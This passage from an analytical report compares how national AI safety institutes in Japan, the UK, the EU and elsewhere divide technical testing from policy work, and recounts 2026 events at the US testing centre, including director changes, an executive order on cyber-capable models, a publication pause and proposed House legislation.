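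- three for management, including budgets, contracts and recruitment;
- one for work with foreign institutes;
- one for surveys of how people use AI, including improper uses.

None of these posts is explicitly for testing models. The expansion could therefore create a new division inside J-AISI between permanent engineers who run tests and visiting officials who write guidelines. The officials would know what the ministries need, but many would leave after helping with one or two editions of a guide.

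J-AISI says that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are in short supply. In December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed letting J-AISI pay more than the civil service does. The committee also wanted the Cabinet Office to help supervise J-AISI, which would require a change in the law. This could give J-AISI steadier funding and more direct access to the centre of government, but it would have three supervisors instead of two.

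### What the AI Act adds to J-AISI's work

The Liberal Democratic Party's committee wants the world's leading developers to ask J-AISI to test their models before release. The Cabinet Office's plan would move J-AISI toward that role. The institute would first build an environment for third-party tests, then assess whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, create deepfakes or infringe copyright. UK AISI also tests for help with weapons, but copyright is a more Japanese concern, and the plan includes it partly because of Japan's AI Act.

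Under Article 16 of the Act, the government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights. The Cabinet Office expects J-AISI to provide technical support on biased decisions in education and hiring, as well as on deepfakes and copyright. It also wants J-AISI to give officials technical information to help them keep high-risk products off the market, and to help write voluntary guidance and binding rules where necessary.

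This is a big change for an institute that has mostly advised companies. Suppose J-AISI finds that an image generator produces fake photographs of real people in 30 of 100 attempts. A guide for companies would present this as an example of something to fix. In an Article 16 investigation, the company might dispute how J-AISI chose the 100 prompts, so J-AISI would need much better records of its method.

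The Act gives J-AISI no power to demand a model. The ministries would conduct the investigation and decide on any guidance, so technical evidence would remain separate from policy decisions. In the draft Basic Plan, the government promises to keep reviewing the Act, and J-AISI's results could influence that review.

### The United Kingdom: testers inside a ministry

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its testers and the officials who write AI policy work for the same minister. J-AISI describes this arrangement as a way to unify decisions about policy and technology.

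When the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it wrote that the institute would "not determine government regulation". The institute would provide evidence and technical tools, possibly including methods for checking whether companies complied with regulations. The department also intended an international scientific report on advanced AI, for which the institute provided the secretariat, to inform policy without making recommendations.

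The department also said the institute would pass its latest findings to the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the same department, to help keep the UK's rules up to date. If a test showed that a model could attack the power grid, the result could therefore reach policy officials without going through another ministry or a steering committee.

In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, UK AISI also claims to have "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. An employer has reason to make a job sound influential, but the claim fits the institute's position in the department. It is much harder to know what ministers do with the institute's advice, because most of that advice is private.

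Being close to ministers may also help an institute get access to models. In October 2026 there were reports that the White House had restricted Britain's early access to new American models. The UK's AI minister then confirmed that Britain would keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. The testers could not have settled that question through technical skill.

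The line between technical and policy work in the UK could become less clear if Parliament passes the clause the government tabled in October on inspecting AI companies. Ministers would probably need UK AISI's expertise to use this power. The institute could still avoid writing the rules, but its tests might become part of enforcing them.

### The European Union: testing and enforcement in one office

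The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. J-AISI's March report describes a "unified team" that both handles the law and encourages AI use.

The Office still has an internal division. When the Commission announced its structure in May 2024, it planned five units:

| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Identifying serious risks from very capable models; ways of testing them |
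| Regulation and compliance | Applying the AI Act consistently; investigations and penalties |
| Excellence in AI and robotics | Funding research |
| AI innovation and policy coordination | Carrying out EU AI strategy and encouraging businesses to adopt AI |
| AI for societal good | International projects in areas such as weather and health |

Separate units of the same office therefore handle testing and policy. If the safety unit finds that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it can pass the result to the compliance unit without involving another organisation.

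The Commission has had legal powers to act on such a result since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from the model's developer. It can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

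Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do some of the testing. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and manipulation. The contractors can supply tests and results, but only the Commission can decide whether a company has broken the law.

Unlike in the UK, companies cannot simply refuse to cooperate with a tester that has these powers, but they may volunteer less information and have their lawyers check every answer. The Office also has to expect a company to challenge its method in court, which should encourage careful records but could slow testing.

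### South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts foreign institutes into three types. In its view, the UK and US build testing ability inside government, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source software and the research community to put safety tools into practice. It wants Japan to combine the best parts of all three. The classification helps compare methods, but countries of the same type can place their policy staff very differently.

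**South Korea** combines technical and policy work in its institute, which belongs to ETRI, a public research organisation for electronics and telecommunications. Korea AISI's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, lists three jobs for the institute. The first is to "take the lead in AI safety policy", and the others are to run experiments and study new risks.

South Korea's AI safety institute and J-AISI held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). On the first day, the Korean participants discussed both their policy research and their model evaluation. They also introduced their red teaming of systems that handle more than text.

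South Korea's AI safety institute has a firmer legal basis than most because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. But the science ministry enforces the Act, so although the institute "leads" policy, it still depends on the ministry to make anything compulsory.

**Singapore** divides the work mainly between a university and a government agency. In 2024, the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. IMDA, the government agency for media and digital technology, works on AI policy but also organises an international red teaming challenge. The institute does substantial technical work for a small country, and led much of the Network's second and third joint testing exercises.

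**Canada** launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The federal industry department is responsible for the institute, while the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity, run research programmes. The department can therefore set priorities without employing all the researchers. In July 2025, the institute and UK AISI announced a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which is one of the Canadian institute's larger projects. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion.

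**France** created INESIA in early 2025 by linking existing bodies instead of building a new one. Its members include the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. The economy ministry and the prime minister's office for defence and national security coordinate them. The members already had specialists and equipment, so France could start quickly, but members must agree before they can run a test together.

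**India** announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research organisations under the government's IndiaAI Mission. In guidelines published that November, the government proposed a separate group of officials to coordinate AI policy, with the institute providing technical advice. India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, but it does not belong to the Network and did not take part in the three joint exercises.

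### The countries compared

The table includes the US centre for comparison. A dash means that there is no comparable public figure.

| | Host | Staff | Budget | Power over developers | Where the line runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, an agency under two ministries | About 30; 60 planned for the 2026 financial year | ¥8.8 billion for expansion | None of its own; will support inquiries under the AI Act | Between ministries and institute; until 2026 also between teams |
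| United Kingdom | Science and technology ministry | About 200 | £100 million at the start | None; clause before Parliament | Between the institute and policy officials in one ministry |
| European Union | European Commission | About 60 | – | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Between units of one office |
| South Korea | ETRI, a public research organisation | – | – | None of its own; a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Hardly at all within the institute |
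| Singapore | A university | – | – | None | Between university and government agency |
| Canada | Industry department, with outside research bodies | – | C$50 million over five years | None | Between department and research bodies |
| France | A network of existing bodies | – | – | None of its own | Between coordinating offices and technical bodies |
| India | A network under the IndiaAI Mission | – | – | None | Between officials and research organisations |
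| United States | NIST, a standards agency | About 60 | $10 million in 2024 | None; voluntary agreements | Between agencies |

The staff figures come from J-AISI's March 2026 report, and some are doubtful. Japan's total includes people who work there part-time. About 90 of the UK's 200 staff were technical experts in September 2025. J-AISI put the US centre's staff at about 60, but a week later Japan's Cabinet Office used a 2024 figure of about 30. The European Commission originally planned more than 140 people for the whole AI Office, so J-AISI's figure of 60 may cover only some of its units. The budgets are even harder to compare because they cover different periods and purposes.

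UK AISI has published far more model tests than J-AISI. It also has more than six times as many staff, a much larger starting budget and early access to the leading American models, so its place inside a ministry may not explain the difference. With the same advantages, J-AISI might have done as many tests, even with its council and steering committee.

Size also explains only part of the difference. Singapore ran the models for the Network's test in ten languages, and it did not need a developer's permission because the models were open-weight. Smaller institutes may therefore be able to test open-weight models more than unreleased ones, wherever their policy staff work.

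Comparing one institute before and after a reorganisation would be fairer than comparing countries. Even that comparison would be difficult in Japan, because J-AISI is changing its teams, staff, budget and duties at almost the same time. If it publishes many more test results in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new structure helped or whether 60 people did more than 30. A better measure would be how long J-AISI took to answer each question from a ministry, and what the ministry did with the result. J-AISI could start recording this now, before it grows to 100 people.

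## Should testers be independent of policymakers? The United States in 2026

The US centre is part of NIST, a standards agency, so its testers used to work at some distance from the officials who decide AI policy. During 2026 the White House brought them closer. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain attention and perhaps money. Americans had a similar argument about dangerous chemicals more than 40 years ago.

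### The case for separation

Suppose a government has promised that AI companies can release new models quickly, and its testers find that one model can help a beginner attack a hospital's computers. If the testers work for the officials who made the promise, those officials may ask for softer wording or hold the report back. The testers may also learn to avoid awkward questions, and then there would be no record of any pressure.

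Separation can also protect testers from managers in a policy office, who may be tempted to judge them by whether their results were convenient. A manager in a technical agency can judge them by their methods.

Findings can also lose value if readers suspect interference, even when none has occurred. In a hypothetical example, readers think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The institute's tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 5% of safe ones. If readers trust the institute, a reassuring report should lower their estimate from 20% to about 3%. If they think officials change 30% of worrying findings to reassuring ones, the same report should lower it only to about 9%.

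### The case for integration

Testers who don't know what officials have to decide may answer the wrong question. A health minister deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know whether an attack works on the software that hospitals use, and how soon criminals could copy it. The minister can't learn either from a benchmark score.

Working together also saves time. A government may have a new model for only a few weeks before its release, so a finding that takes two weeks to pass between agencies may arrive too late. Testers who work closely with security agencies can learn what real attackers are trying, which is often secret, and design their tests accordingly.

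Officials may also be more willing to pay for tests they use. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US centre in the 2026 financial year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about one eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. UK AISI is inside a ministry, but that may not be why it has more money.

### What the 1983 report recommended

In the early 1980s, Congress asked for a study of whether the government should separate the scientists who estimated the risks of chemicals from the officials who regulated them. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means using facts to work out how a hazard could affect people's health. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, considering economic, social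 and political concerns as well as the science. For a pesticide, scientists assess the risk when they estimate how many extra cancers it will cause, and officials manage the risk when they decide whether to ban it.

A full chemical risk assessment covers whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm depends on the dose, how much of the chemical people encounter, and how large and uncertain the overall risk is. Most AI tests are closest to the first part. They measure what a model can do, but seldom how many people would try to misuse it or how often they would succeed.

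The committee thought that assessment involved value judgements. For example, scientists often had results only for high doses and had to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low ones. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". An AI tester makes a similar choice when setting the cut-off for counting an answer as a leak of personal data.

The report often helps supporters of organisational separation less than its famous distinction between assessment and management suggests. The committee wanted every agency to keep the two distinct, but it did not recommend any particular structure. It had looked at four regulatory agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, and found no clear evidence that political influence on assessments depended on how separate the assessment and management staff were.

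The committee also rejected proposals to move risk assessment into a body outside the regulatory agencies. It expected such a body to respond more slowly and produce less useful reports. It thought assessors needed to know which policies were under consideration so they could estimate people's exposure under each one, and that decision-makers needed to hear directly from the assessors how weak the evidence was. It also thought the main problem was a lack of data, which no reorganisation would fix.

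The committee preferred safeguards that would work in any structure. It said that before an important decision, an agency should publish a full written assessment that separates its scientific reasons from its policy reasons. Scientists from outside the agency should review the assessment, and agencies should follow common guidelines when the data are incomplete. The committee wanted this to apply to important decisions *not* to regulate, because they can also affect people's health.

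The committee therefore asked for clear thinking and openness, and advised against a separate organisation. It acknowledged that its evidence about structure was limited, because the agencies differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. Its advice also fits chemicals better than some AI tests, because publishing the details of a successful cyber attack could help someone repeat it, a risk that publishing a cancer study does not carry.

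### Three directors in four months

The Commerce Department created the US centre, and FedScoop points out that Congress has never formally authorised it. The centre therefore has no law of its own that sets its duties or protects its director.

In April 2026 the centre's new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised the case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna wrote that many people blamed the loss on the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The letter does not establish the motive, but if those people are right, the case is a serious example of politics overriding technical skill.

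Chris Fall, a former science official, took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place and a removal by the White House in another. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

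In May the Commerce Department also removed its page about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Visitors first saw an error message and were later redirected to the centre's general website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, which did not necessarily mean that the agreements had ended. Some federal officials had publicly worried that government access to unreleased models would attract foreign spies, but nobody has shown that this concern led to the removal.

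### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a new review process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA. They had 60 days to design the process, which works roughly as follows:

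1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for measuring how well models can carry out cyber attacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

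The order rules out using this process to require a licence for new models. It also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons.

NIST has a minor role. The three leading agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process. But the order does not list either official among those the NSA's director must consult when deciding which models qualify. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the order with a draft from May and finds that the Commerce Secretary was a late addition to the consultation.

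The other notable change cut the period of access from up to 90 days in the draft to 30. Some people in industry wanted only 14. Thirty days is enough for the one to two weeks of standard testing that UK AISI planned in 2024, but it would be tight for a study with human volunteers.

The order is less clear about who decides what outsiders may see. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took the phrase to include decisions about sharing, which would let an intelligence agency control the release of test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the phrase to the choice of covered models.

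The White House completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. Outsiders therefore knew that companies could volunteer for tests, but not how the government would run them or what would happen after a worrying result.

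### What the centre stopped publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause publication of its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. The report, which Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials behind the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

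In November, the Associated Press story on ABC News went further and stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because NIST's list of the centre's updates includes several later publications. One is the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which must have come out after the reported instruction because the model did not appear until 16 June.

| Kind of publication | What happened after the reported instruction |
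|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Continued, with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and an item on GLM-5.3 |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Reportedly missing from the latest assessments |
| Separate reports on new American models | None on NIST's list |
| American models' scores, for comparison | Continued in the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments |
| Technical guidance | Continued, with incident practices in October and a draft on uplift in November |
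| The government's voluntary testing framework | Completed in August, still unpublished on 10 September |

DualChem, the centre's chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, also came out in October. The pause therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start or narrowed the instruction later. If they narrowed it, they did so before the new framework was complete, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July.

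Even for American models, the change may be smaller than it sounds. NIST's incomplete list includes a pre-release model test done jointly with UK AISI, from when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The other model assessments on the list, including those from before June 2026, are of Chinese models. This suggests that separate public reports on American models were already rare, so the instruction may have prevented future reports more than it ended a regular series.

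The missing findings on propaganda differ because the administration itself had asked for them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the centre had stopped publishing such findings. It is unclear whether an official ordered this or the centre had not done the tests.

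Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published score is correct. The centre's recent assessments cover in detail how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, but include much less about the weaknesses of American models that far more Americans use. Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. The centre can test the leading Chinese models without permission because they are open-weight, but it needs permission to test most of the leading American ones. But the same pattern would also result if officials wanted to publicise only the weaknesses of foreign competitors.

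### Security reasons and the replies to them

The reported reason for the pause was concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or biological weapons. This is a sensible reason to keep some details secret. A report on which hospital software a model could break into, and how, would help criminals until someone fixed the software.

The security argument is a weaker reason to publish nothing about a model. UK AISI withholds details of its most dangerous tasks but publishes results for some named American models. The argument also does not justify keeping the basic rules of a voluntary framework secret, such as how the government protects a company's information. The White House has given no detailed public defence of the pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

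Some officials also objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo. However, there is a good argument for involving the NSA, because it knows much more about real cyber attacks than a standards agency does, and its involvement does not require the centre to stop publishing.

Senator Ted Budd made roughly this argument in a letter on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the order's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the centre to work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". In his view, public findings help other researchers build better tests and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd belongs to the president's party, so his objection was not simply partisan.

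Khanna's letter of 13 August was more critical. He asked why the directors had left, why the page on company agreements had disappeared and why the centre could not publish its reports. He also asked how the department would deal with advanced Chinese models while the centre had no permanent leader, and whether it would test future ones for propaganda. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer.

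Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary, who is formally in charge of the centre, while Budd wrote to two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios. If members of Congress are unsure who controls publication, they cannot easily hold anyone responsible for it.

### Closer to the White House

Budd may have chosen the right people. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns left the centre and Fall joined, and well before the order.

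The same report described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The centre has a role in the new testing framework, so its leaders need to work closely with the agencies that run the framework. But the White House could have improved coordination with regular meetings or a liaison officer, without changing whom the centre's leaders report to.

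On 8 November the Associated Press story on ABC News added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. Critics in the story worried that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and better funded. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

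An informal reporting line to the White House is harder to judge than a formal transfer. If the law moved the centre there, Congress and the public would at least know who was responsible. Under an informal arrangement, NIST still appears to be in charge, and outsiders can't tell whether a scientist or a political adviser decided to withhold a report.

The centre's new name is much weaker evidence of political control over its tests. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports an order for the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The change was political, but it was not aimed at the centre and does not affect how testers score a model. In October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence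 Force"*, 2026) and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his chief AI official. Several powerful offices therefore have an interest in the centre's work.

### The House bill

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a basis in law. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) keeps it inside NIST and renames it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It combines elements of separation and integration:

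| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the director? | The Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary |
| Whom can the director advise? | The National Security Council and the White House science office, directly |
| Must the centre publish its guidance? | Yes, after consulting AI developers |
| Must it publish its evaluations of models? | No; the director may publish them |
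| Can it regulate companies? | No |
| How much money can it receive? | $20 million a year for the 2027 to 2032 financial years |
| How long does the law last? | Five years |

Under this arrangement, testers could advise the White House without belonging to it. The centre would have to report each year to committees in both houses of Congress, which would give it an audience outside the administration. The Secretary could study whether to move it out of NIST or turn it into an agency of the Commerce Department.

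The bill would offer only limited protection against a repeat of the events of 2026. It would give the director legal power to publish an evaluation, which would make an instruction to stay silent harder to justify. But it sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on the reasons for dismissal, so a Secretary who disliked a report could replace a director who wanted to publish it.

A stronger version could make a public summary of each evaluation the default and require written reasons for withholding one. The summary could leave out anything that would help an attacker. This would resemble what the National Research Council wanted from chemical regulators, and it would not require a new organisation.

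The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, a week after its introduction. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little. He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and to remove the bill's limit of 15 specialists hired outside normal civil service rules. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a record kept by a physics organisation, lists no action after the committee vote, though it may be out of date.

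### Independence from AI companies

Companies, as well as governments, can threaten a tester's independence. A company that dislikes a report by the US centre can refuse the centre access to its closed models next time. Testers who know this may word their findings gently. A company could also offer access on conditions that rule out the most revealing tests.

The House bill would leave this problem in place and might make part of it worse. Information that a developer gives the centre could become public only with the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the developer. These promises would encourage companies to share more. But the bill does not make clear whether "information" includes the scores the centre gets from running a company's unreleased model. If it does, the company could block publication of the results.

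Companies have similar influence over private testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI companies either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do it. A testing firm that wants more work has a reason not to upset its client. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit testing firms, assign them to models and pay them with fees from AI companies that opt in. A firm would then have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, because the AI company would neither choose it nor pay it directly.

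The memo recommends private testers partly because it expects federal agencies to become less independent, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced their freedom from political influence. But the federal government would oversee the clearinghouse, so a president who wanted favourable results could try to influence which firms received accreditation. And as long as the scheme is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part.

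A wider draft bill from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would make audits compulsory. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", give it enough access and let it report to the US centre, which would issue the licences. The auditors would check whether a company followed its published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a civil penalty of $1 million per violation and industry complaints about aggressive audits and data sharing.

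This draft would solve much of the access problem, but it would change the centre's relationship with companies. A company's engineer can now show the centre's staff a weakness without giving evidence to a regulator. If the centre also licensed auditors and received their reports of violations, companies might be more careful about what they told its testers. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, which FedScoop describes as funding for the whole centre.

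The Federation of American Scientists' other memo suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified tests under the June order. The NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. The research centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The memo acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources.

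These centres would be independent of AI companies but would rely on government contracts, often from the defence department, which includes the NSA. The table compares them with the other options.

| Who does the testing | Main dependence on government | Main dependence on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre today | Budget, director and permission to publish | Voluntary access to closed models |
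| A firm that the developer chooses | Little | Choice, payment and access |
| A licensed auditor under the wider House draft | Licence | Payment, and probably choice |
| A firm that a clearinghouse assigns | Accreditation | Access, and whether the company takes part |
| A federally funded research centre | Contracts | Access, unless the government provides it |

None of these testers is independent of everyone, so using more than one kind would be safer than looking for a fully independent one. If a government laboratory and an accredited private firm test the same model with separate methods and benchmarks and get the same result, it is less likely that a ministry or a company has influenced it.

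### What the US case can prove

The events of 2026 are good evidence that being part of a technical agency does not by itself protect an institute. The centre was part of NIST throughout, yet it lost two directors, and officials outside NIST could reportedly decide what it published. Because it had no law of its own, it had few ways to resist.

None of this is evidence that officials changed any test result. The critics in the Associated Press story feared this could happen, but neither they nor the two former officials pointed to an altered finding. Proving a change would require comparing the testers' original report with the version that reached ministers or the public. The centre's private reports on American models might be as frank as ever.

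The case also can't show whether formal separation would have worked better, because the White House changed the centre's leadership, reporting line and publishing during the same few months, while models were becoming much better at hacking. A fully separate institute might have kept publishing, or it might have lost its access to secret information and its influence on the June order. Being close to policymakers does not always stop an institute from publishing, since UK AISI has kept doing so from inside a ministry.

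Much of the evidence about the US centre comes from anonymous officials, some of it second-hand. Anyone can check the strongest facts, which are the text of the order, the missing page, the publications on NIST's site and the long gap without a permanent director. If the centre resumes reports on American models in 2027, including unflattering ones, the fears about its new reporting line will look less justified. If it continues to publish only on Chinese models, even with more money and staff, it will be harder to explain the lack of reports on American models as a temporary security pause.
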